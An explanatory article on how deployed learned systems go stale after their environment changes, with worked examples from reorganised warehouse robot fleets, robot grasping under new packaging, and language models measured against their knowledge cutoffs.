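# When a deployed system's learned policy goes out of date: reorganised warehouses, old language models and closed roads

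## What it means for a learned policy to go stale

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data or practice rather than from rules that somebody wrote by hand. Developers usually train the program first, adjusting its internal numbers until it does its job well on examples or in a simulator, and then deploy it to make decisions in real use. Most developers freeze the program before deployment, so it keeps behaving as it did on the last day of training while its surroundings change. A program has gone stale when those changes make it perform worse than it did at first, even though nobody has touched its code.

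Most of the vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, and the environment produces a new state and a *reward*, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. For a warehouse robot, the state might consist of its position, load and battery charge, and the actions might be to drive, turn, lift or recharge. The reward might be one point for each delivered item, minus a small amount for each second of travel. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over the long run.

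Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the usual practice "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it for deployment, and retrain only when performance has fallen. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played with a frozen policy, and so did the backgammon program TD-Gammon decades ago. Freezing did them little harm because the rules of Go and backgammon don't change. But the practice has spread far beyond board games. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), deployment counts as "test time" for most deployed deep-learning models, which means they may not adapt.

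### A world with fixed rules

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It is a tuple

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R \rangle$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s, a)$ gives the reward for taking that action there. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the sum $R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

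Neither $P$ nor $R$ changes over time, so the world they describe is *stationary*. If a left turn at some junction led to the loading dock with probability 0.99 last year, it still does today. Such a world has a best policy, and an agent that has found that policy has nothing left to learn, so a learning rule designed for the model can slow down and eventually stop. Behdin and colleagues trace the custom of freezing policies partly to this mathematics.

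*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) describes a changing world by putting a time index on every part, so that $P$ becomes $P_t$ and $R$ becomes $R_t$. It also adds an observation function $O_t$, which maps the state to what the agent observes, since a camera rarely captures everything that matters. The world is non-stationary if at least one of these parts changes in a way that affects decisions. Researchers commonly let just the transitions, just the rewards, or both vary. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) left open how much an agent can still learn when every part may change.

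An environment's transitions can stay the same while objects in it move. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The scene differs at every step, but an agent can learn the rule. If the obstacles start to move at random, the transitions have changed.

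### Three cases

Suppose a robot has learned to fetch goods in a warehouse, and the operator then rearranges the shelves and closes an aisle. The transitions have changed, because driving forward from a spot where that used to lead to the next junction now brings the robot up against a rack. New packaging or new lamps change only the observations, since the camera images differ but the routes still work. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing policies under such disturbances, draws nearly the same distinction. Camera, lighting and colour changes act mainly through observations, while moving a goal or an object can also alter transitions and rewards.

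A language model learns from text that runs up to a certain date, its *knowledge cutoff*. We can treat the user's question as the state and the model's reply as the action. When an election changes who governs a country, the question of who governs it reads exactly as it did before, but the reply that used to be right is now wrong. The reward for the same action in the same state has changed, and the question contains no sign of the change.

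When a road closes for construction, both the transitions and the observations change for a driverless car. A ramp that used to lead onto the freeway now leads into a work zone, and the car sees temporary signs and cones. Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026).

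Like most deployed systems, these three are not pure reinforcement learners. A language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting text, while robots and driverless cars typically combine learned components with maps and hand-written planners. The vocabulary of reinforcement learning is still useful because each system turns observations into actions that somebody can judge, and because knowing which part of the MDP changed helps identify which part of the system needs repair. A closed aisle calls for a new map, unfamiliar packaging for a better vision model, and an election for new facts. The outdated material can also be outside the trained numbers. Run and Ding study agents whose numbers stay fixed while their behaviour depends on a *context* of past experience and retrieved notes. Such an agent can act on a stale note as easily as on stale information learned in training.

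The same change can be assigned to different parts of the MDP. Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, in *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list the hazards for an automated warehouse vehicle, including a changed layout, and trace each to one or two parts of the MDP. Wibowo and colleagues count a layout that stays fixed during a run as part of the starting state. On that reading, a closed aisle puts the robot into an unusual state but doesn't change the transition function. Both descriptions are consistent, but they differ in whether the state covers the whole building or only the robot's own situation. We use the narrower state here because it is closer to how a robot with a fixed map behaves. The layout is then part of the transition function, so closing an aisle changes that function.

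### Kinds of shift and their tempo

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Statisticians classify shifts for systems that predict a label $y$ from an input $x$. They split the joint probability of the two, which they can do in either order:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while the relation $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on sunny days and then used in snow, where the pictures look different but the same objects count as cars.

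In *label shift*, the frequencies of the labels $P(y)$ change, while each label still produces the same sort of input. Suppose a camera sorts parcels into damaged and intact, and a certain kind of dent is 20 times as common on damaged parcels as on intact ones. If 1 parcel in 100 is damaged, a parcel with that dent has about a 17% chance of being damaged. If a rougher carrier takes over and 1 parcel in 10 arrives damaged, that chance rises to about 69%. The camera should now set aside some parcels that it used to let through, even though damaged parcels look the same as before.

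In *concept shift* the relation $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. The language model after the election is one example. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, call this "real" drift, as opposed to the "virtual" drift of covariate shift, and give the example of symptoms that point to a different illness once a new strain has emerged. The categories can overlap, as the dented parcels show.

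These categories describe data, and different causes can produce similar data. Barboza and colleagues imagine a hospital where the sickest patients are both more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as well as before. A model retrained on the new records may then estimate a different effect for the treatment.

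How badly a policy does also depends heavily on which part has shifted. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published tests of policies for a simulated robot hand. One method, PIE-G, lost about 30% of its success rate under a severe change of colours and 81% under a severe change of camera view. Another, SGQN, lost more under the colour change (64%) than under the camera change (43%). The percentages are approximate because the researchers had to read the training scores off published graphs, but the reversal is too large to be explained by reading errors. Calling a policy "robust to distribution shift" is therefore not very informative without specifying the shift.

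Shifts also differ in speed. A *sudden* shift replaces the old conditions at a definite moment, as when a crew closes a road. In a *gradual* shift, as Khan and Sadaoui describe it, the old and new conditions alternate for a while and the new ones slowly predominate. They separately list *incremental* drift, which moves through intermediate stages, as a changing climate does, though some researchers treat it as a type of gradual drift. Research on continual reinforcement learning has mostly modelled change as a series of separate tasks with abrupt switches. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) instead smoothly varies a hidden quantity that governs the environment's transitions, for example along a noisy sine wave.

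A *recurring* shift brings old conditions back, so staleness can be temporary and a stale policy can be worth keeping. *LongBusBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents that control buses, has conditions A for one hour, B for four hours and then A again for three, and the agent isn't told when they change. During B, the control program stored for A is at least 10% worse than the best alternative. MEMBus, an agent with a managed memory, abandoned that program after 2.47 hours and returned to it in 98% of cases once A was back. A comparison agent took 3.75 hours to abandon the program and returned to it in only 12% of cases. Waiting times after A returned were 5.88% lower with MEMBus.

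### Where the changes come from

Behdin and colleagues name four sources of change after deployment. The first is the agent's own actions. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one sort of content alters what its users like, and a ride-hailing system that sends a driver across town changes where drivers are available for the next request. The second is outside dynamics, which covers everything that would change without the agent, such as seasons, markets, regulations and worn joints. Closed roads and moved shelves also belong in this category. The third is a change in goals. A warehouse operator may decide that breakages matter more than speed, which makes the old policy wrong even if no shelf has moved.

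The fourth source is novelty, by which they mean situations outside anything the agent met in its finite training. They argue that such situations are bound to turn up because the world is so much richer than any agent. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* recounts how the StarCraft program AlphaStar met one after only a handful of matches against people. The game had not changed, but the player MaNa found a strategy that AlphaStar could not answer.

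Wibowo and colleagues would not count all four as changes in the world, because for them a shift requires a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the interaction. If users' tastes are part of the state and respond to recommendations by a fixed rule, a change in those tastes is a consequence of the recommendation system's actions, not a shift. The disagreement is partly about classification. Behdin and colleagues want to show that a deployed agent should never stop learning, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether a situation is new to the world or only to the agent, though anyone diagnosing a failure needs to know which it was.

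### Stale, unprepared or never competent

A learned policy is stale when it fails because the world has changed since training. The failure can look the same from outside when the system enters a setting that already existed during training but that it never learned, or when it was never good at the task. The test for staleness is whether the same policy would have succeeded at the same task under the earlier conditions.

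A robot that gets stuck in an aisle that closed on Monday has a stale policy, because the same policy would have driven through on the Friday before. A driving policy that learned on highways and goes wrong at a roundabout is unprepared rather than stale, because it would have gone wrong there last year too. In the driving tests that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed, a method called SVEA did slightly better in mildly changed weather than in training, yet lost about 96% of its score on unfamiliar layouts with roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels, even though no road had changed. A language model that gives the wrong year for a treaty signed in the 1950s, when the right year appears throughout its training data, is not stale either. The correct answer has not changed and the model never learned it, so new data about the present will not help.

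The test requires holding the policy fixed while the conditions vary. *When Experience Helps or Hinders* (2026) does this with robots by starting two branches from the same saved policy and controller state. From round 16, the robot's turning becomes less effective in one branch, without any announcement, while the other continues as before. Both branches keep learning until round 30, so the cleanest comparison is in the first round after the change, when the policy still reflects the old conditions. Later results also depend on how well each branch learns.

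Outside an experiment, the earlier conditions are gone, and how much this hinders testing depends on the system. A language model is easy to test because anyone can look up what was true at its cutoff, but testing a robot or a car takes a simulator or good records of earlier runs.

A policy's reward should be compared with that of the best alternative available now, which is how *LongBusBench* defines a stale program. A fall in reward alone doesn't show that a policy is stale, because a closed aisle may make every route longer, and then even the best possible policy earns less than it used to. Inputs can also stay steady when the environment has changed. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left side 70% of the time, with a camera that shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and the camera shows a mirror image. The image shows "left" in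 70% of starts both before and after, so the mistake stays hidden until the agent moves.

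## Finding what is stale in a reorganised warehouse

A robot that keeps driving at a closed aisle must have learned its routes by trial and error, but most planners for large warehouse fleets search a map instead. A reorganisation can still seriously disrupt such a fleet, because it relies on several programs and some of them learned from the old layout. A map records where robots can drive, and a localisation program works out where each robot is. A route planner assigns jobs and chooses paths that keep the robots from colliding. Some operators add a learned model that forecasts traffic, and at the picking stations a robot arm may have learned to grasp the goods.

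If throughput (the number of jobs finished per unit of time) falls after a reorganisation, the operator has to work out which of these programs is out of date, because one may need an edited map and another may need days of training. Three common changes affect the programs differently. Re-slotting means moving stock to other shelves, for example to bring popular goods closer to the stations.

| Layer | Shelves move | Stock is re-slotted | Packaging changes |
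|---|---|---|---|
| Map and localisation | Needs a corrected map | Needs corrected stock records | No effect |
| Route planner | Replans on the corrected map | Replans, though jams may form elsewhere | No effect |
| Tuning and learned priorities | Keep much of their benefit in simulation | May lose benefit if traffic flows change | Little effect |
| Learned traffic forecast | Takes the new layout as input, but may predict less well | Takes new destinations as input, but may predict less well | Little effect |
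| Learned picking | No effect | Little effect, unless a station gets unfamiliar goods | May have to relearn |

### Maps and search

A search-based planner works on a graph, a set of locations joined by the moves that robots may make between them. It computes a fresh path for each job, so it has no stored routes that could go out of date. Once somebody deletes the moves through a closed aisle, the next search goes round it. *Late Autumn* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a planner of this kind, which takes about 5 milliseconds to replan after each pickup or delivery. A reorganisation is more likely to disrupt localisation, which is how a robot works out its own position. Robots that read markers on the floor can still locate themselves when shelves move, but robots that match laser scans to a stored outline of the racks can lose their position until somebody records a new outline.

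Paul and Deshmukh (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest*, give some idea of how relearning compares with replanning. They trained agents on simple grids, then added walls and cells of "lava" that end the attempt, and measured how quickly different learning methods recovered. Their own method, ERPO, begins with a mixture of the old policy and a random new one, and withdraws the old one step by step. After each batch of attempts it updates the new policy $\pi$ by

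$$\pi_{\text{next}}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{f(s,a)}{\bar f(s)}$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the average return of the attempts in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, and $\bar f(s)$ is the mean of these returns over all actions, weighted by how likely the current policy is to take each one. An action that does better than the average for its state becomes more likely. On the grids with walls and lava, even the closest rival methods needed up to ten times as much practice. Starting the rivals from the old policy helped them only slightly compared with starting from scratch, and on a grid with enlarged cliffs most of them never settled on a good policy either way.

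Paul and Deshmukh also ran a 100-by-100 grid with 20% new obstacles, where ERPO's paths averaged 116.05 steps after retraining. A\*, a standard search method that extends the most promising partial path first, averaged 118.41 without any training. A\* finds a shortest path if its map is correct and it never overestimates the remaining distance, so ERPO's 2% shorter average probably reflects differences in the set-up, such as the start and goal positions, rather than better routes.

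A\* search did much worse on a simulated frozen lake, losing thousands of points because it ignored how close its route ran to the holes. Paul and Deshmukh suggest that plain search may be unsuitable where moves have uncertain results. This matters less in a warehouse, where a robot that drives forward nearly always ends up where the map predicts. A closed aisle is therefore a minor problem for a robot with a current map, but a robot that learned its routes by trial and error has to unlearn the aisle through repeated failed trips, at a pace that depends on how strongly each failure corrects its estimates.

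*When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must keep its own map current. Every simulated day, the agent walks from the centre of a 15-by-15 grid to food in a corner, and it can observe only the cells next to it. Barriers fill 30% of the grid, and about 10% of them move overnight. One move in 50 goes astray, so the agent's estimate of its own position drifts. The agent records what it observed and when, learns how much to trust observations of each age, and draws a likely map from them. It then plans a route with A\* and replans whenever it runs into an unexpected barrier.

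This agent, which kept a map, averaged 80 steps to the food, compared with 15.5 for a planner with perfect information. An agent with no lasting memory, which followed the scent of the food and wandered at random when blocked, averaged 200, and one that remembered yesterday's route instead of a map averaged 209. With no changes and no stray moves, the map-keeper had needed 18 steps and the route-follower 39. Both did worse with changes and stray moves, but only the map-keeper still did clearly better than the scent-follower. A single new barrier can make a whole route unusable, but it changes only one cell of a map.

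Madani and colleagues also tried a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns the value of each move from rewards. On a grid with no barriers, it averaged 80 steps to reach the food over the first 20 days and took about 200 days to bring that average down to 20 steps. With barriers on 10% of the cells, its learning became unstable, and on some grids it still needed tens of thousands of steps after several days.

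How long a memory stays useful depends on how fast the warehouse changes. If a fraction $c$ of the barriers moves each day, a barrier seen $d$ days ago is still in place with probability about $(1-c)^d$. At $c = 0.1$, that probability is 90% after one day and 81% after two, and it falls below half within a week. If only 1% of the barriers moved each day, it would stay above half for over two months.

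Madani and colleagues found conditions under which memory stops helping, but they give no single rate of change at which this happens. When the food appeared each day in one of four corners at random, the map-keeper took 159 steps with five days of memory, about the same as the scent-follower, and 129 with ten days. When the food alternated strictly between two corners, an agent with one day of memory took 178 steps, worse than with no memory, because yesterday's corner was always wrong. With two days of memory it took 28. Large errors in the agent's position could also remove the advantage of a map, even if the barriers changed slowly.

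A warehouse fleet has an easier job than this agent. The operator normally knows where the goods are, floor markers keep position errors small, and when one robot meets a blocked aisle, the control system can mark it for the others. But the fleet still depends on such reports, and a reopened aisle is harder to notice than a newly blocked one because no robot will try it while the map shows it as blocked.

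### Tuning for one building

Traffic can be poor even when robots replan immediately. According to *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026), which presents a method for designing warehouse layouts, the layout determines whether traffic under a fixed planner spreads out or funnels into bottlenecks, and so how many robots the building can sustain. Robots also crowd towards shelves that hold popular goods. A reorganisation can therefore lower throughput even if every program is up to date, in which case the operator needs a better layout rather than new training. The method estimates congestion by planning single trips between shelves and workstations, without simulating the whole fleet, so an operator could make this estimate before moving any shelves.

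A planner tuned to one building can go stale. Tang and colleagues had coding agents based on language models rewrite a general planner for a simulated floor with 100 robots, modelled on an existing warehouse. In six separate campaigns, the agents raised throughput by 22% to 60%. Much of the gain in three of these campaigns came from rules about narrow corridors. On this floor, 470 of the 691 free cells lie in corridors one robot wide, where a robot that stops to load holds up all the robots behind it. One rule gives priority to robots leaving a corridor. Another makes the planner less likely to assign jobs that lie behind an occupied cell.

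Tang and colleagues then ran the tuned planners, unchanged, under other conditions and compared them with the general planner. On a more open layout with 13 station lanes instead of 8, the tuned planners kept 57% to 91% of their throughput gain. The corridor rules probably helped, because the code detects corridors in any map it is given and the new layout still had narrow aisles. With 60 robots instead of 100, the tuned planners kept only 25% to 43% of the gain because there was less blocking to prevent.

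A change in the orders reduced the tuned planners' advantage more than the change of layout did. In the original simulation, half of the jobs brought goods in and half took them out. When 80% took them out, most deliveries headed for the same eight station lanes. The four planners tuned by Claude models were then only 3% to 10% better than the general planner, and the two tuned by GPT models were 6% worse. A change in what customers order could therefore make the tuning stale even if the layout stayed the same. Tang and colleagues say that a real warehouse's layout and processes rarely change, but they recommend a new tuning campaign when the mix of orders does. Their own campaigns took 7 to 34 hours, though the four Claude campaigns reached 65% to 86% of their final gain in under two hours.

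These results are from simulation, and they don't show whether the tuning had gone stale, because Tang and colleagues compared the tuned planner with the general one and didn't retune it for the second layout. The tuned planner beat the general one there, but retuning might have improved it further.

The learned part can also be a neural network inside the planner. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses prioritised planning, which plans the robots' paths one at a time, each avoiding the paths already planned. The planning order matters a lot in a crowded building. A network trained by reinforcement learning to find good planning orders proposes one, and search still computes the paths. On the layouts used in training, throughput was on average 25% higher than with a random planning order.

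Zheng and colleagues trained the network on a floor shaped like a warehouse of the automation company Symbotic, then tested it without retraining on four altered layouts. One had shorter aisles, one had longer aisles, one had the inbound and outbound docks swapped, and one had the docks interleaved. The learned orders beat random ones on all four, by the largest margins on the layouts with longer aisles and interleaved docks. This is encouraging for warehouses that rearrange their aisles within the same building.

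The result may not extend to a warehouse that grows. The network stores a separate trained vector for each location, and Zheng and colleagues kept the map the same size so that the vectors would still match their locations. A location that held a rack during training but is now open floor may have a vector that was barely trained, though the four tests suggest that the network copes with some of this. Training for 120 robots took about four days on one graphics processor. Before retraining, an operator can compare learned and random orders in a simulation of the new floor. If the learned orders no longer do better, the planner can go back to random ones while the network retrains.

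### Predicted traffic

Amazon has deployed more than a million warehouse robots and uses their records to train models of how a fleet moves. The company knows exactly which algorithms the robots run, but Durham (2025) explains in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets* that simulating a couple of thousand of them faster than real time would take too much computing, because the fleet already uses all its available computing time to improve its plans. A learned model can estimate much faster where traffic will build up.

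*DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes four such models. They learn from production records of storage floors, where robots carry whole shelves to workstations, and sortation floors, where robots carry single packages to drop-off points. Each model predicts what the robots will do next from their recent positions, destinations and loads. Repeating the prediction step by step gives a forecast of the next 60 seconds. The models differ mainly in how they represent the floor.

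| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | How the layout enters | Position error | Congestion delay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | The 100 nearest floor locations and 100 nearest objects, relative to each robot | 8.68 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 700,000 | A list of all locations with their positions, types and connections | 16.11 m | 9.6% |
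| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | An image with one pixel per floor cell, plus a learned vector for each coordinate | 25.02 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | A graph of locations and permitted moves | 10.75 m | 14.2% |

The position error is the average distance between predicted and real paths after the best possible alignment in time. The congestion delay error compares the predicted and real shares of travel time that robots lose to delays caused by other robots. The robot-centric model did best on both. The image-floor model did badly, and its forecasts included large jumps in robots' positions from one second to the next. The models differ greatly in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of their designs.

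All four models take the layout as an input, so Amazon can give them a rearranged floor without retraining, though they may not predict well on it. The robot-centric model has the best chance of predicting well, because it describes everything relative to the robot, and a stretch of aisle with a junction at the end looks much the same in any building. The image-floor model adds a learned vector to each coordinate, which could tie its predictions more closely to the floors it was trained on.

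The published test doesn't show how a rearrangement affects the models' errors, because it doesn't compare the same floor before and after one. Amazon Robotics evaluated the models on "7 days across 7 warehouse floors that were held out during training", which can mean that the floors were new to the models or only that the days were. The errors in the table therefore measure how well the models predict either on unfamiliar layouts or during another week in familiar buildings.

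Durham writes that DeepFleet already helps assign tasks and route robots around congestion, which makes the deployed robots 10% more efficient. Amazon describes the gain as a 10% improvement in the fleet's travel time. The figure gives only a rough sense of how much a reorganisation could affect efficiency because, like the simulated results for planners, it doesn't compare a working warehouse before and after one. If a new layout made the forecasts useless, the building would lose about that 10% gain. If the forecasts were wrong and the planner sent robots around jams that never formed, it could lose more.

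Stale forecasts are easy to detect. Every prediction covers the next minute, so the operator can soon compare it with the robots' real movements. If the position error jumps on the day the shelves move and stays high, the forecasting model needs new data. If the error stays where it was while throughput falls, the problem is more likely to be the layout or the planner. The operator can also collect training data from the rearranged floor quickly, since 1,000 robots working around the clock record 24,000 robot-hours a day.

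### Picking up goods in new packaging

A robot arm that has learned to grasp from camera images has no map to correct. *Never Stop Learning* (Julian, Swanson and colleagues, 2020), a Google study, tested how such an arm handles change. The study began with a policy trained on 580,000 recorded grasp attempts and another 28,000 made during training, covering about 1,000 different objects. The policy succeeded in 86% of attempts on a difficult set of six unfamiliar objects.

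The arm picked up labelled drink bottles 98% of the time, even though it hadn't practised on any. Simply changing the colour of the work surface had no effect, and neither did ordinary household lamps. With completely transparent bottles, success fell to 49%, and the arm often closed its gripper where two bottles touched, as if it couldn't tell the inside of a bottle from the outside. A new label or carton colour therefore probably wouldn't have made this policy stale, but a switch from cardboard to clear plastic might have.

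To adapt the policy, Julian and colleagues let it make up to 800 attempts under the new conditions, at about a hundred an hour. They then resumed the original training from the old parameters at a quarter of the original learning rate, drawing half the examples from the old data and half from the new.

| Change | Before | After 100 attempts | After 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent bottles | 49% | 65% | 66% |
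| Chequered work surface | 50% | 71% | 90% |
| Harsh lighting | 32% | 52% | 63% |
| Gripper 1 cm longer | 75% | 80% | 69% |
| Gripper moved 10 cm sideways | 43% | 60% | 98% |
| No change | 86% | 84% | 89% |

Each percentage comes from 50 or more attempts, so the standard error is at most about 7 percentage points. When nothing had changed, the retrained policies scored from 78% to 98%, depending on how many new attempts they had learned from. The results for the longer gripper are therefore hard to interpret, but the gains for the chequered surface and the displaced gripper are far too large to be due to chance. The gain for transparent bottles is smaller, though it was similar with 100, 200 and 800 new attempts. With 25 or 50, the arm did no better on them than before retraining.

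Adaptation depended on the old training. Networks that started from random parameters and learned from 800 attempts reached only 27% on the transparent bottles and 0% on the chequered surface. Those 800 attempts were less than 0.2% of the data needed to learn the task from scratch. Julian and colleagues also adapted a single policy to all five changes in turn, and at each stage it scored about as well on the newest change as a policy adapted to that change alone.

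An arm at a picking station makes hundreds of attempts in a normal working day, so it can collect this data on the job. Deciding when to stop training on it is harder. In one test, which used 400 attempts with the displaced gripper, the success rate rose until about 500,000 training updates and then collapsed to below that of the unadapted policy. Nothing in the training process indicated this, and Julian and colleagues found the turning point only by testing the policy on the real robot at several stages.

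## Finding what is stale in a language model

A robot arm has to make dozens of grasps before anyone can tell whether its policy has gone stale. A language model is quicker to test because many facts have a date, so a developer can sort questions by date and look for the point where the answers start to go wrong. But an old model can fall behind in at least four ways, and a test that catches one may miss the others.

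Some facts in the training data have since changed, such as who holds an office or the rate of a tax. The model also never read about events that happened after the cutoff. These new events are easier to notice as gaps, because a question about one often names something that isn't in the training data, while a question about a changed fact contains no such clue.

Changes in software can also make a model stale. In 2023, the developers of pandas, a Python library for working with tables, removed `append`, a command that programmers had used for years to add rows. A model that learned from older code may still use it, but this kind of staleness is easy to find because the program stops with an error when someone runs it.

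The fourth problem is that a language model has no clock. Unless its instructions include today's date, it has to guess the date from its training text. The guess is often too early, probably because people keep writing about a month for years afterwards, so the training text has little about the last months before the cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models for their own cutoffs. xAI's Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year earlier than the date xAI had declared. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, although OpenAI's date was July 2024. A model that has the wrong date can get a person's age wrong or treat a past deadline as a future one, even if every fact it learned is still true. Putting the date in the instructions prevents most of these errors.

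Outdated facts do the most harm when nobody asked about them directly. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 model whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The European Union had made that level its legal limit in February 2024, about four months after the model's knowledge appears to end. The model based its advice on older, less protective American thresholds and gave no sign that its information might be out of date. The question mentioned no date or law, so it gave no obvious reason to check whether the answer was current.

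### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually publish a single knowledge cutoff for each model. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed that this date can be years off for a particular subject. They defined a model's *effective cutoff* for a source such as Wikipedia as the date of the version the model matches most closely.

To find it, they used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

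$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Text that resembles the training data gets a lower figure. Cheng and colleagues collected 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023, and looked for the month in which each model's perplexity was lowest.

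The RedPajama model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was in the middle of 2019, even though its training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The rest of the data came largely from web crawls, and a crawl made in 2023 still picks up many pages that nobody has updated since 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from versions older than 2023. Programs meant to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. The training data for another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020 because other sites had copied the articles.

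Three older models did match their stated date for Wikipedia, March 2020, almost exactly. Their developers had deliberately included that month's copy of Wikipedia three times in the training data. Cheng and colleagues found that a version of one of these models trained without the repetition had an earlier effective cutoff.

On *New York Times* articles, by contrast, the models' perplexity began to rise in early 2020, just when their web data ended. A newspaper article rarely changes after publication, so older copies usually match newer ones. An encyclopedia entry, a tax guide or a page of software documentation exists in many versions, and copies of the old versions may outnumber copies of the current one. Someone who relies on the published cutoff could therefore get outdated tax rules from a model that is accurate about last year's news.

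Perplexity measures how well a model predicts wording, so it is only an indirect measure of which facts the model has learned. A model could predict the 2019 wording of an article best and still correctly answer a question about a 2022 event. The models tested were also small by present standards, and developers may have cleaned up their data since. Asking questions is a better way to find out what a current model has learned.

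### Scoring a model on dated questions

A dated test starts with questions whose answers first became known on a particular day. The tester groups them by month, puts all of them to the same frozen model, and plots the score for each month. If $A(m)$ is the accuracy on events $m$ months after the cutoff, the decline can be summarised by fitting a line:

$$A(m) \approx A_0 - b\,m$$

The slope $b$ is the number of percentage points lost per month. Some months may have harder questions than others, so a second model with a later cutoff should answer the same set. If both models do badly on the questions from a particular month, those questions are probably hard, but if only the older model does badly, its knowledge probably doesn't extend to that month.

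In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou and colleagues compared a model trained on text from before a two-year test period with a control model trained on text that also covered the period. On one collection of news, the older model's perplexity was about 16% higher, and the gap grew the later the test text was written. A larger model had the same problem.

Pęzik and colleagues built a test for current chatbots. They took about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably in advance. One question is who was shot outside a New York hotel on a certain morning in December 2024. The tested model should give a short answer or write "I don't know". A second model scores the answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters. The researchers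 then use a statistical method called changepoint detection to find dates at which the average score drops abruptly, without specifying the number of drops beforehand.

| Model | Cutoff declared by the developer | Drops in the score | "I don't know" and similar answers after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
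| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

The last drop came within about three months of the declared cutoff for the first three models, but ten months before it for GPT-OSS-120B. That model also still answered about two thirds of the questions on later events, with an average score of only 0.19 out of 2, so most of those answers must have been wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly all such questions, which is much safer for a user who can look the answer up elsewhere.

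Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped early, from 1.25 to 0.93 at the February 2023 boundary, and Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developers may have trained it on less material from later dates. But the share of questions it declined also rose, from 29% to 47%. If a declined question scores zero, the model averaged about 1.75 on the questions it did answer in both periods, so it answered fewer questions about 2023 and 2024 but no less accurately. It could have read less about those years, or later training could have made it more cautious about recent events. A test that lets models decline should always report the share of questions declined alongside the average score.

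Knowledge of single events tends to end abruptly, but skills that depend on general familiarity with the world fade more slowly. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) presents Daily Oracle, a benchmark that generates forecasting questions from each day's news, which models must answer without seeing the article. The tested models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from about 65% in January 2020 to about 51% in December 2024, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. They lost roughly a quarter of a percentage point per month, although the period includes months before some of the models' cutoffs. No single missing fact explains such a smooth decline. Forecasting requires knowing who the main actors are and what has happened lately, and an old model's information about both becomes a little more outdated each month.

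A single model gives only one curve, but developers can compare successive versions of a model using TiC-LM, a benchmark that researchers at Apple and elsewhere published in 2025. It contains 114 snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024, for training a model step by step, and dated tests drawn from Wikipedia, question-and-answer sites and software documentation. Testing every version on every period shows how fast each one goes out of date and what later versions have forgotten. The researchers found that the best balance between new and old training text depends on the subject, so a single slope for the whole model can be misleading, and a company that uses a model for tax advice should measure the slope on tax questions.

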